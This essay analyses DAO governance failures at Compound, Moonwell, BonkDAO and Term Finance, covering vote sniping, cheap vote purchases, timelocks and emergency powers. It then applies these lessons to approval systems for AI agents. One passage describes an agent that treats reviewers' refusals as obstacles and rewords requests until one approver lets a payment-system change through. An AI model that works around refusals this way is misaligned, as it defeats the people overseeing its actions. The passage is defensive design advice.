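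## Compound, 2024: a treasury transfer won in the last minutes of voting

A group of buyers openly asked Compound's DAO for money three times and won the third vote under the DAO's own rules. Unlike the attacker at Tornado Cash, they did not have to deceive voters about the code.

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum, and holders of its token, COMP, govern it. According to Compound's documentation, anyone with 25,000 COMP of voting power can submit a proposal. After a two-day review, the contract records everyone's voting power, and voting runs for three days. A proposal passes if it has a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. It then waits two days in a timelock, after which anyone can execute it.

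In 2024, only the proposer could cancel a proposal that had passed, unless the proposer's own voting power fell below 25,000. An earlier version of the system had a guardian. Compound's *Migration to Governor Bravo* (2021), the proposal that installed the new rules, listed "Removal of the guardian" as a feature, along with the proposer's right to cancel at any time before execution. Compound still had a separate pause guardian, which could stop parts of the lending service but not a payment from the treasury.

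### Two defeats

The proposals came from Humpy, a pseudonymous trader known for buying large amounts of governance tokens, and an associated group called the Golden Boys. In 2022 Humpy had used voting power at Balancer, an exchange, to steer newly issued tokens to a particular trading pool. Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that Humpy collected $1.8 million in tokens from the pool in six weeks, while Balancer earned $18,000 in fees.

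On May 6, 2024, *Treasury to Invest 5% of COMP holdings into goldCOMP Vault* (Humpy, 2024) proposed that Compound invest 92,000 COMP for a year in a product run by the Golden Boys, with average returns of 10%. The tokens would go to a multisig that the group controlled. The next day Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, which advised Compound on security, warned that five wallets had just delegated more than 228,000 COMP to the proposer. The delegated tokens came from the exchange Bybit. With the proposer's own tokens, they made up 325,333 votes, or 81% of the quorum.

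Humpy cancelled this proposal, number 247, on May 10, with 710,978 votes against it and 95,865 in favour. According to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*, Humpy promised to answer the criticism with a "Trust Setup". This was a contract that would hold the tokens and let the multisig invest or withdraw them only when Compound's voters had enabled that step.

Proposal 279, for the same amount on these terms, lost in July by 578,664 votes to 118,530. Wintermute, a trading firm that votes in many DAOs, had pointed out that voters could permit a withdrawal but only the Golden Boys could make one. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that Proposal 279 was a test of how many votes the opponents could raise. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, but Humpy could see from the result how many votes the opponents had raised.

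### The last 34 minutes

Nine days after Proposal 279, the group submitted Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. Compound's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the text that voters saw, described this as 5% of the treasury's COMP, although Humpy had given the same percentage for 92,000 COMP in May. Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO* put the share at a quarter. The share may have been closer to a third, since the treasury held 1,578,587 COMP on August 20, according to Compound's *Recall of COMP Delegated via the Delegate Race* (2025). The 5% figure is about right only as a share of all COMP in existence.

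Lewellen warned that the proposal seemed timed to put the vote on a weekend, when fewer members would be active. Voting opened late on Thursday, July 25, and closed on Sunday.

Thirty-four minutes before voting closed, Proposal 289 had about 118,600 votes in favour. That was almost the same as Proposal 279's final count and far below the quorum, so anyone checking the tally would have expected another defeat. Another 563,591 votes in favour then arrived, the last of them eight minutes before the deadline. These late votes made up 82% of the total in favour, and the proposal passed by 682,191 to 633,636. Only 57 addresses had voted, according to ForkLog.

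Pahari and colleagues traced the votes in favour to 29 addresses that together held 853 COMP before late March and had gathered about 682,000 by late July. About 560,000 of those tokens came through four exchanges, mainly KuCoin and Bybit, and the group borrowed another 118,089 from Compound itself. A snapshot of token balances could not stop the group, which actually held the tokens. Opponents on the forum, meanwhile, were still expecting about 325,000 votes.

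### Why more opponents did not vote

Pahari and colleagues blame voter apathy. Opponents had won twice and probably expected to win again. In most DAOs, members can also watch the running count, so people who see their side far ahead have little reason to pay the fee to vote. Late voting, or vote sniping, takes advantage of this by changing the count when the other side has no time to respond.

The paper overstates the decline in opposition when it says that fewer people opposed each successive proposal. Its own figures show that votes against fell from about 711,000 in May to 579,000 for Proposal 279, then rose to 634,000 for Proposal 289. If opponents had cast as many votes on Proposal 289 as they did in May, they would have defeated it by about 29,000 votes.

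Many of the largest holders never vote. alextnetto.eth and colleagues say that these are mostly exchanges and investment funds, which stay out because of legal compliance, the security of tokens they hold in custody, or lack of interest. Participation is also low across DAOs generally. The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities Of DAOs* cites a study by two academics in Madrid that found half of all DAOs have fewer than ten voters.

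Late voting is easier to fix than low turnout. Angle, Origin and Frax, three financial DAOs, extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches quorum late. Lido, which pools ether for investors, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Illuvium, a game project, encrypts votes until voting ends, so nobody can see which side is ahead. ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025) gave Compound an automatic extension for late quorums. The extension would have applied to Proposal 289, which reached quorum in the final 34 minutes, but it isn't triggered by a late change in which side is winning.

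To raise turnout, Compound delegated the votes of 300,000 treasury tokens to selected members, under a plan introduced in August 2024. A 2025 proposal would have recalled those tokens on the grounds that the delegation gave power to people who had not risked their own money, and that after another round, the votes lent out by the treasury would probably exceed the quorum on their own. Voters rejected the proposal.

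### Attack or lawful win

Lewellen called the campaign a governance attack because the Golden Boys kept trying to take funds against the wishes of every other delegate. Pahari and colleagues also classify it as an attack. In The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024), Humpy replied that "'Steal funds' is a wrongful & misleading phrase", because the Trust Setup permitted only a limited set of actions. Ogle, whom Humpy had named as a member of the multisig, had not known about the vote. Ogle described the group as self-serving but not malicious, and guessed that it wanted to make money for everyone, including itself.

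The rules support Humpy's reading. The group bought tokens on the open market, published the code, and won a majority with a quorum. Investors also buy control of companies, and alextnetto.eth and colleagues compare the episode to the 1988 takeover of RJR Nabisco, an American food and tobacco company. But company law usually limits how far a controlling shareholder can use the company's money at other shareholders' expense, and Compound's contract had no such limit.

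The terms of the investment are a better reason to call it an attack than the timing of the votes. The Golden Boys would have gained the voting rights over the invested tokens. alextnetto.eth and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the group's share from 6% to 11% of all COMP, or about 1.1 million votes, far more than opponents had cast in any of the three votes. To recover the money, the DAO would have had to outvote the group and then rely on the group's own multisig to make the withdrawal. A majority that appeared in half an hour could therefore have become permanent, whatever Humpy intended.

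### Two days to bargain

Only the two-day timelock now delayed the transfer, which only Humpy could cancel. About an hour after the vote closed, a Compound developer known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 290, which would put the timelock under the control of a community multisig.

Proposal 289 had to wait about 14,400 blocks in the queue, and Compound would record voting power for Proposal 290 about 13,140 blocks after its submission. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds, so Arr00 had roughly four hours after Proposal 289 entered the queue to submit Proposal 290. If Arr00 had waited until the next day, the Golden Boys could have used the 499,000 COMP to vote against it.

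Proposal 290 still needed three days of voting and its own timelock, so it could not have stopped the payment. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* makes the same point about the delegates' emergency proposals. But Proposal 290 did threaten Humpy's future influence, because it would give the multisig control of the timelock, and the multisig could then install a voting contract that ignored Humpy's votes. According to The Defiant, Compound also threatened to issue a new token to everyone except those who had voted for Proposal 289. The group had a lot to lose, since its COMP was worth about $33 million at the time.

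On July 29 Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, offered a settlement. Under the terms Haig reports in *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, Compound would pay 30% of its current and future reserves to holders who locked up their COMP, if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289 before midnight. Humpy did so, and the $24 million stayed in the treasury. The payments to holders still needed a separate vote, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024).

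Without the timelock, the money could have left the treasury on Sunday. The delay gave Compound time to bargain but no power to refuse the transfer, so the outcome depended on Humpy valuing the tokens enough to settle. The settlement's payments, made in proportion to locked COMP, would favour the largest holders, and Humpy had just become one of them.

On August 10 a member proposed restoring a veto by letting a community multisig cancel proposals before execution. The measure, Proposal 304, passed by 1,398,783 votes to none. Even if those included all of Humpy's votes, the other 717,000 would have been enough to defeat Proposal 289.

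The new veto expired on February 17, 2025, before Compound had renewed it. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) dates from March 26, so the DAO went more than five weeks without a veto. The role lapsed again on September 11, and the next renewal proposal came three days later. In February 2026, seven months before the following deadline, Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended the role to 2030. An expiry date keeps a veto from becoming permanent by default, but a DAO can lose the veto if nobody keeps track of the date.

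### Votes for sale in 2026

Pahari and colleagues found seven other large DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, with the same three weaknesses: anyone can buy enough votes, nothing prevents late voting, and nobody can cancel a malicious proposal. Nine DAOs in their sample execute proposals without delay after the vote.

BonkDAO, which manages a treasury of the joke cryptocurrency BONK on the Solana blockchain, had no delay either. On July 6, 2026, it announced that attackers had taken about $20 million through a malicious proposal, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*. Antipov (2026), in *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов*, reports that BonkDAO also said the attackers had bought a large amount of BONK beforehand, and that it had identified the exchange wallets they used and informed law enforcement.

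Most of the other details come from outside analysts. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) gives the quorum as 1% of the token supply. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that the attacker bought 882.1 billion BONK over two days, just above the 879.95 billion required, and that three votes in favour were enough. The treasury transfer ran in the same transaction that closed the vote, so nobody had time to respond, not even the two days that Compound had.

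A delay protected another DAO in August 2026. The exchange Binance noticed a suspicious proposal aimed at the DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million less than 48 hours before the proposal could take effect, and helped stop it (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*).

In October 2026 a last-minute vote reportedly gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, a lending service. The attacker created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral was gone soon afterwards. This account is less certain than that of the BonkDAO case because it comes from one blockchain researcher, Spreek, and EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) quotes no statement from the project.

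### What control costs

A DAO can estimate how attractive it is to such buyers by dividing the value that a winning vote controls by the cost of winning it:

ratio = value controlled ÷ cost of control

If the ratio is above one, an attacker who takes everything makes a profit even if the purchased tokens become worthless. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) estimates that the attacker spent $4.4 million on votes and took $21.2 million, a ratio of about 4.8. Batycka's *Moonwell hit by governance attack* reports that in March 2026 an attacker needed only $1,800 of tokens to put $1.08 million at risk at Moonwell, another lending service, a ratio of 600.

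The purchase price can overstate the cost of the votes, because the buyer still owns the tokens afterward. The voting wallet started selling about an hour after the theft from BonkDAO and sold $5.3 million worth of BONK, according to Rekt. If both estimates are right, the attacker recovered the whole cost of the votes.

For the same reason, a ratio below one does not make a DAO safe. Humpy's group gathered about $33 million of COMP to win a transfer of $24 million, a ratio of 0.7. But the group had borrowed part of that COMP and could sell the rest later. Its votes could also have moved much more than the $24 million in Proposal 289. The treasury's COMP alone was worth about $76 million at that price, which would make the ratio 2.3.

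A higher quorum makes a DAO more expensive to control, but it can also stop the DAO from deciding anything. In October 2026 Abracadabra, a lending project, passed a vote to shut itself down only after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, values the 300 million tokens at about $26,000. If a DAO cannot get enough members to vote, it can instead limit how much is at stake in each vote, for example by capping how much a single proposal may spend.

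### An approval that ignores the refusals

A permission system for AI agents has a similar weakness if it checks only whether somebody approved. Suppose a company lets an agent change its payment system once any of six engineers approves the request. Four engineers refuse and explain why. A fifth, on call late on Sunday, approves it, and the harness runs the change. The four refusals have no effect, just as the objections on Compound's forum had no effect on its contract.

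This can happen even if the agent has no plan to get around anyone. It may treat a refusal as an obstacle, reword the request and try again, at any hour. If a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly accepted at each review, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real reviews are not independent. Reviewers who know about earlier refusals may look harder, while those who see only the latest version may assume a colleague has already checked it.

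The harness should therefore record refusals. When the agent submits a similar request, the reviewer should see the earlier objections and what has changed. At Compound, this comparison would have shown that the amount requested had risen from 92,000 to 499,000 COMP while the stated share of the treasury was still 5%. The company could also send the new request to the people who refused the earlier one, or require more approvals after each refusal.

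Review periods should count only the hours when reviewers are working. A 24-hour wait that starts on Friday evening may end before anyone has looked at the request. Urgent repairs can't wait until Monday, so the company needs someone on duty who can approve them. It can limit weekend approvals to changes it knows how to undo.

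## Compound, 2021, and Moonwell, 2026: waiting periods that delayed the repair

In September 2021, Compound's members approved an upgrade that contained a mistake. The repair had to go through the same week-long process as any other change, so it was delayed by the same timelock that gave Compound time to bargain with Humpy in 2024. Moonwell had a similar accident in February 2026. Nobody manipulated the vote in either case.

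### Two characters at Compound

Compound rewards its users with its COMP token. Tyler Loewen submitted Proposal 62 to let each market pay COMP to lenders and borrowers at different rates. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* dates it to September 21. The proposal passed by 729,781 votes to none and executed on September 29. Within hours, some users could claim far more COMP than they had earned. Kurt Barry, a smart contract specialist quoted by NewsBTC, traced the error to two places where the code tested for "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

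Anyone could have read that code during the eight days before it ran, but nobody caught the mistake.

That night The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) quoted Compound Labs, the company that first built the service, as saying that deposits and loans were safe. The bug affected only the rewards. According to a guide by the risk firm Gauntlet, a pause guardian in services built on Compound's model can stop deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations. Reward claims are not on that list, so stopping them took a vote.

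Within hours, the developer Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have turned off all COMP rewards until someone found a proper fix. It won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other companies' programs that relied on claiming COMP. Loewen's Proposal 64 repaired the bug without breaking those programs. It passed unanimously and executed on October 8, nine days after the faulty upgrade, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021).

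### How much Compound lost

Compound Digest reported that by mid-October users had returned 163,000 of the wrongly claimed COMP and still held about 200,000. Another 130,000 had been exposed to the bug but never left the contract. CoinMarketCap, a price-tracking site, valued the COMP still at risk at up to $43 million, which implies a price of about $330 per token if it meant those 130,000. At that price, the three amounts total about $163 million, close to the $162 million in the Tom's Hardware headline. But that total includes the COMP that never left the contract. Users took about $120 million and returned about $54 million, leaving a loss of about $66 million.

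CoinMarketCap put the loss at $70 million by October 1, so these figures suggest that around $50 million more left the contract in the following week, while members already knew about the bug and were voting on how to stop it. The estimate depends on a changing token price, but *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* (Drage, 2021) also reports a further exploit before the patch took effect.

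Compound could not take the tokens back. Its founder, Robert Leshner, asked people to return 90% and keep the rest as a reward, and warned that Compound would otherwise report the money to the US tax authorities as income. He soon called this approach "bone-headed". A later proposal, number 65, was designed to cancel excess rewards that users had not yet claimed, but it would only record what users owed if they had already claimed theirs.

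### Was the timelock a mistake?

Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound had adopted the process to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. After the accident, a newsletter from the governance platform Tally raised the case for shorter delays. A few large holders still dominated voting in many DAOs, which in theory made a hostile takeover less likely, and slow repairs had just proved expensive.

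The 2024 vote weakens this argument, since a small group did win and only the timelock delayed its payment. Proposal 63, an emergency repair written in a few hours, is another reason for caution. It received 87% of the vote before its author concluded that it would do too much damage. If Compound had let majorities execute urgent fixes immediately, this one would have broken other services.

A shorter timelock for everything would therefore have replaced one risk with another. Compound lacked a power limited to stopping reward payments quickly, and it needed to work out in advance what stopping them would break.

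### Four minutes and five days at Moonwell

Moonwell, the lending service that faced a cheap governance attack a month after this accident, did have a fast way to limit damage. The accident began at 6:01 p.m. UTC on February 15, 2026, when proposal MIP-X43 took effect. The proposal, which 99.1% of votes had supported, changed how Moonwell received prices for many of the tokens it accepted.

One of those tokens was cbETH, which represents ether that customers have deposited with the exchange Coinbase to earn rewards. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get its price in dollars, Moonwell had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, but the new setup left out this step and valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12.

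Moonwell's borrowers put up collateral worth more than their loans. If the collateral falls too far in value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange, which is called liquidation. Bots watch for these opportunities around the clock. Because the price was wrong, a bot could repay about a dollar of someone's debt and receive a cbETH token worth $2,200. Bots seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million. Other users put up a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price, with no reason to repay it.

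Four minutes after the change, Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the incorrect price and cut the cap on total cbETH borrowing to 0.01, as Rekt's *Moonwell* recounts. This stopped new loans but not liquidations, which depended on the price. Correcting the price required a vote and a timelock that together took five days.

Anthias Labs could act in minutes because Moonwell treated caps differently from other settings. In an earlier proposal to Moonwell, Gauntlet had asked for the power to adjust caps without the usual three-day vote and timelock, and had promised to stay within stated limits.

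The accident left Moonwell with $1,779,045 in bad debt, loans that no longer had enough collateral behind them, across eleven tokens. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) puts the total at about $1.8 million. Separately, about 181 borrowers had net losses of $2.68 million, according to a recovery plan that MEXC summarizes. The plan offered them about $310,000 immediately and the other $2.37 million over twelve months, out of fees that Moonwell had yet to earn. It also needed a vote (The Cryptonomist, 2026).

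It is less clear here than at Compound how much of the loss the five-day wait caused. Rekt reports that the bots had already seized all 1,096 tokens when Anthias Labs cut the cap, but also that liquidations continued afterwards. The recovery plan covers liquidations up to February 18, which supports the claim that they continued. But the bots started within the same block as the change, so a large part of the damage may have happened before any person could respond.

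Moonwell may also have had a better emergency power than the one Anthias Labs used. In May 2024, its voters approved a five-member Security Council that could pause liquidations, according to Moonwell's proposal to appoint the members. If the council still had that power in 2026, it could have protected the remaining borrowers during the wait. Rekt's account doesn't mention a pause.

### What the AI model contributed

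The incident became widely known because a line in the record of the code change credited Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), Claude co-authored the faulty code.

Rekt's list of the edits credited to Claude does not establish its conclusion that "the AI made the error". The listed edits are better handling of number formats, a step to avoid installing the same price source twice, the removal of an unused import and a stricter test. The missing multiplication is not among them. An AI model did help write the change and did not point out the wrong price. GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that reviewed all four changed files, and the human reviewers also missed it.

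The stricter test checked that each price was above zero, so a price of $1.12 passed. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer who examined the change afterwards, said that automated testing catches this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but that Moonwell had no test for whether a price was plausible. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who had first blamed Claude later took a similar view and criticized the testing.

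Such a test could also run at execution. If the contract had compared the new price with the old one and blocked the switch when they differed by more than, say, 20%, cbETH would have kept its old price source and nobody would have needed to react in four minutes. Moonwell had good reason to add this check, because in November 2025 another price source had reported a price of about 1.65 million ether for a single token, which left $3.7 million in bad debt.

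### Fast brakes and slow changes

Both accidents suggest that people should be able to stop an activity or tighten a limit within minutes, while anything that loosens a limit or spends money should wait. If someone lowers a cap by mistake, users lose some business until it goes back up, but after a mistaken increase the money may be gone before anyone notices. An attacker also gains much less from being able to lower a cap than from being able to raise it, so a DAO can let a few people lower caps without trusting them with its funds.

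Some lending services have built this into their rules. Under Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*, a manager called the curator can lower a cap immediately but must wait out a timelock to raise one. The curator cannot stop users from withdrawing. A change that shortens the timelock must wait out the existing delay, during which a guardian can cancel it. Multipli's *Governance and Emergency Controls* makes emergency pauses immediate, forbids the guardian to loosen any limit, and requires changes to settings to wait at least 24 hours.

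It can be hard to tell whether a change adds or reduces risk. Correcting the cbETH price meant raising it from $1.12 to $2,200, which let holders borrow much more against the same token. Anyone who could do that instantly could also set a price far too high and borrow real money against worthless collateral. Moonwell therefore had a reason to make price changes slow, even though the delay hurt its borrowers. It would have been safer to pause borrowing and liquidations immediately and correct the price through the normal vote. But if the collateral's real price fell during five days without liquidations, nobody could close the loans before they became bad debt.

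The rules also need to specify who may end a pause. Moonwell's 2024 proposal lets the guardian switch functions off and on at any time, but later allows only a vote to switch them back on. If members left this contradiction unresolved, they would have to settle it under pressure in an emergency.

Someone on Compound's forum suggested a different kind of fast repair, a rollback that the community could trigger to undo a flawed proposal's changes. A rollback has an advantage over a new emergency patch like Proposal 63 because it restores code that has already run for months. It would have stopped Compound's overpayments but would not have recovered COMP that users had already claimed.

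Even fast emergency controls depend on someone noticing the problem. In August 2026 an attacker manipulated the price of the MAMO token and took almost $9 million from Moonwell. *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid raised the alarm about an hour after the attack began. Moonwell then cut its borrowing caps to almost zero, but most of the damage was already done. Lower caps from the start would have limited the loss even if nobody had noticed the attack.

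### How long to wait

A simple calculation can illustrate the trade-off for slow changes. Suppose there is a chance p that a queued action is harmful, and that it causes a loss L if it runs. Somebody notices and cancels a harmful action after an average of τ hours (the Greek letter tau), and each hour of waiting costs c. If people are equally likely to notice in any given hour, the chance that nobody has noticed after T hours is exp(−T/τ). The expected cost of waiting T hours is then

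pL·exp(−T/τ) + cT

The first part is the expected loss from harmful actions that nobody catches, which shrinks as the wait gets longer. The second part is the cost of delay, which grows. It is worth waiting longer as long as another hour prevents more expected loss than it costs. The two are equal when (pL/τ)·exp(−T/τ) = c, so the best wait is

T* = τ·ln(pL/(cτ))

if that is positive, and otherwise zero.

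Take an action with a one in a thousand chance of causing a $1 million loss, where waiting costs $50 an hour. These numbers are invented. Without a wait, the expected loss is $1,000. The best wait depends on how quickly people notice problems:

| Average time to notice (τ) | Best wait (T*) | Expected cost with that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 hours | $117 |
| 2 hours | 4.6 hours | $330 |
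| 5 hours | 6.9 hours | $597 |
| 10 hours | 6.9 hours | $847 |
| 20 hours | 0 | $1,000 |

As people take longer to notice a problem, the best waiting period rises to a little over seven hours, then falls. It reaches zero when they take 20 hours to notice, because the first hour of waiting then prevents only $50 of expected loss, the same amount that hour costs. Waiting a day in that case would raise the expected cost to about $1,500. If nobody watches the queue, the whole delay is wasted, as it nearly was at Term Finance in 2026.

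Better monitoring helps much more than a longer delay. Cutting the time to notice from ten hours to two reduces the expected cost from $847 to $330 and also shortens the wait.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is urgent repairs. It treats the cost of waiting as small and steady, but when the queued action would stop an ongoing loss, every hour of delay adds to that loss. Suppose waiting costs $10,000 an hour, and people notice problems after two hours on average. With the other numbers unchanged, the best wait is zero. But people write emergency repairs in a hurry, so the repairs are more likely to be wrong. If the chance of harm is 5% instead of 0.1%, the best wait rises to about 1.8 hours. That is long enough for a second person to test the repair, and far shorter than the five days at Moonwell or the week at Compound.

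The formula also assumes that whoever notices a problem can cancel the action, which Humpy's opponents at Compound could not do. The value of p also changes when an attacker is involved. Some attackers will not try if they expect a long wait, while others will choose a weekend, when people take longer to notice.

Some mistakes are also very hard to notice until the action runs. Nobody reported Compound's error in the eight days before execution, but people found it within hours afterwards. Moonwell's reviewers and voters missed a pricing error that Anthias Labs noticed four minutes after it went live. A small trial is a better safeguard against such errors than a longer wait before execution, which does little. Compound could have started the new reward code with a limited supply of COMP, and Moonwell could have switched one market to the new price source before the others.

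The harm from using emergency powers too often, or giving them to the wrong people, needs a separate calculation, which belongs with the discussion of vetoes and pauses.

### An agent with a queue

A company can apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that runs its online shop. Suppose the agent tries to send a large payment to a new supplier, and the figures in the table's two-hour row apply. The harness would hold the payment for about four and a half hours and alert someone in the finance department who can cancel it. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, so the wait causes little disruption. If the alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads, the company should fix that before it considers a longer delay.

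If the agent discovers that it has listed a $2,200 laptop at $1.12 and that customers are buying it, it should be able to take the laptop off sale immediately. Setting a new price can wait until a person approves it or a check confirms that it is close to the previous price. Likewise, the agent should be able to lower its own spending limit at any time but should need approval to raise it.

Even the power to stop sales needs a limit. Someone could send the agent false reports of pricing errors until it had closed the whole shop. The company could let the agent suspend a few products on its own and require a person's approval for more.

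## Term Finance, 2026: silence counted as consent, and a delay the proposal could remove

On August 23, 2026, an attacker took about $8.5 million from Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, through a proposal that had been public for six days. Depositors had the right to veto changes, and a timelock of about a week was supposed to guard against dangerous ones. Nobody vetoed the proposal, and its first action set the timelock to zero.

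Term matches lenders with borrowers at a fixed interest rate for a fixed period. The attacker took money from six of Term's vaults, pooled funds that specialist firms called curators invest for depositors, and left the lending market alone. The vaults had held about $12.45 million and lost roughly two thirds of it, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026).

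### The case for counting silence as consent

Curators have to adjust a vault's settings often, and few depositors want to vote on each adjustment. At the ETH Meta Vault, which lost the most, earlier proposals had switched a health check on or off and assigned an administrative role. Sawinyh (2026) points out in *Term Finance* that requiring a quorum for every such change would have paralysed the vault. Abracadabra ran into this problem when it had to cut its quorum to a tenth to shut itself down.

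Term therefore reversed the default, so that a curator's change went ahead unless depositors vetoed it. The notice for each change read "Vote YES to VETO the curator's proposed vault parameter changes" and stated that the change could otherwise execute once voting ended. According to The Block's description of Term's documentation, depositors vote while the change waits in the timelock, and a successful veto cancels it.

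This arrangement is sensible if most changes are harmless and come from a firm that depositors have chosen to trust. Depositors can ignore routine changes and object only to the rare one that worries them, or withdraw their money before it takes effect. But somebody has to read the notices, and those who object need enough votes to win.

### 0.017% or 90.7%

On August 17 the attacker deposited half an ether (about $1,000) in the ETH Meta Vault and submitted the proposal a few minutes later. Accounts disagree about how much voting power this deposit gave the attacker. Sawinyh, who wrote about four hours after the theft, calculated that the attacker held 0.017% of the vault's shares and rejected an early report that the attacker had acquired a majority. *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), an analysis by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, reports that the attacker had 90.66% of the votes.

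Both figures are correct. Rekt's *Term Labs* explains that depositors had to exchange their vault shares for a separate token before they could vote, and almost none made the exchange.

| What the percentage counts | Attacker's holding | Total | Attacker's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares in the vault | 0.4852 | 2,838.48 | 0.017% |
| Shares registered for voting | 0.4852 | 0.5352 | 90.7% |

Before the attacker arrived, depositors had registered a total of about 0.05 of a share, worth around $120. To pass, a proposal needed more votes for than against, and at least 5% of the registered votes had to be cast. That 5% came to about $65 worth of shares, although the thresholds themselves look normal.

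The vault held nearly 5,700 times what the attacker paid to control it. At Moonwell in March, the value at risk was 600 times the price of the votes.

Twenty-two minutes after the first theft, a second wallet took another $1.68 million in USDC from five other vaults. It had voted with about half a share in each, worth less than a dollar. Anmol (2026) reports in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* that this wallet held all the active votes. The source of those votes is less clear, because Sawinyh found that the proposer owned no shares in the five vaults when the contracts recorded voting power.

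### How the attacker's vote counted

BlockSec traced the checks in the voting contract and found that it required a majority in favour and a minimum turnout. The attacker's single vote satisfied both. If nobody had voted, the proposal would have failed. Sawinyh concludes that silence approved the proposal, but BlockSec's explanation is more convincing because Rekt and Anmol report the same thresholds.

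Proposals needed votes in favour to pass, yet a curator's changes could go through when depositors stayed silent. Judging by the wording of the notices, the curator's change was probably waiting in the timelock while depositors voted on a separate proposal to cancel it. A YES majority would cancel the change, but if nobody voted, the cancellation would fail and the change would go through. The timing fits this explanation, since voting lasted six days and one hour and the timelock seven days and one hour, which left a day to carry out a veto.

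Term has not confirmed this account, but if it is right, the attacker copied the text of a veto notice, attached other actions to it and voted YES. That would mean a procedure intended only to cancel changes could also make them. If the veto layer had only been able to cancel changes, a thief could have blocked the curator's changes but not moved any money.

Depositors could not have outvoted the attacker. BlockSec notes that the contract took its snapshot of voting power when the attacker submitted the proposal, so shares registered afterwards would not have counted. The only other votes in the snapshot were the 0.05 that depositors had registered earlier, about a tenth of the attacker's.

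### A delay within the proposal's reach

The proposal contained 17 actions. The first three removed the timelock's delay and authorized a component the attacker needed to use the timelock. The others withdrew the vault's ether from the four funds where it was invested and lent all of it to a new investment "strategy", which forwarded it to the attacker. All 17 actions ran in one transaction, twelve seconds after voting closed. Sawinyh checked the timelock in the block before that transaction and found the full seven-day delay still in place.

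The timelock delayed instructions to the vault, but not changes to its own settings. Governance could change those settings through the account that owned the timelock. Whoever a safeguard restrains must not be able to change it.

The delay still needs to be adjustable in case it turns out to be too long or too short. Sawinyh suggests either keeping it out of governance's reach or, as Morpho does, making any change to it wait out the existing delay. Under Morpho's rule, the attacker's change at Term could not have taken effect until about August 30, and the theft could not have happened before then.

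The extra week would have helped only if someone had used it. BlockSec found that nobody had the power to cancel the proposal during the delay, and the earlier calculation showed that a delay gives no protection if nobody is watching.

BlockSec also recommends an absolute minimum for participation, so that an attacker can't win just because few people have registered. If Term had required votes from 5% of all the vault's shares, the attacker would have needed about 142 shares, worth some $350,000, to take about $6.8 million. The attack would have been much harder to finance but still very profitable. The same minimum would have made it harder for depositors to veto a curator. Requiring a large deposit from anyone who submits a proposal would not make vetoes harder. Sawinyh suggests that the proposer should lose this deposit if depositors veto the proposal.

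### Six days in public

The proposal's title and description matched the curator's routine notices word for word, but little else did. The curator's address had created all four earlier proposals on that vault, whereas this one came from a contract only minutes old. Its actions included removing the timelock, and the address of the contract that would receive the money appeared in them six times. The attacker's proposals for the USDC vaults were public for two days with three dots as a title and no description.

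Depositors, the curators and Term itself could all have read them, but there is no sign that anyone did. A right to object protects people only if someone is responsible for reading what they might object to.

A vault can't rely on strangers happening to notice a bad proposal, although Binance's security team spotted one at another DAO in the same month and helped to stop it. IPOR's *vault governance and depositor led security best practices* describes a design in which a named guardian examines each change while it waits and can cancel it immediately, without needing a majority or requiring depositors to register for anything.

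A reader at Term could at least have warned depositors to withdraw. The attacker recalled the vault's ether in a single transaction, so depositors could probably have withdrawn most of it during the six days. Some investments take longer to withdraw, and Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* warns that a seven-day delay does not protect someone whose money takes ten days to get out.

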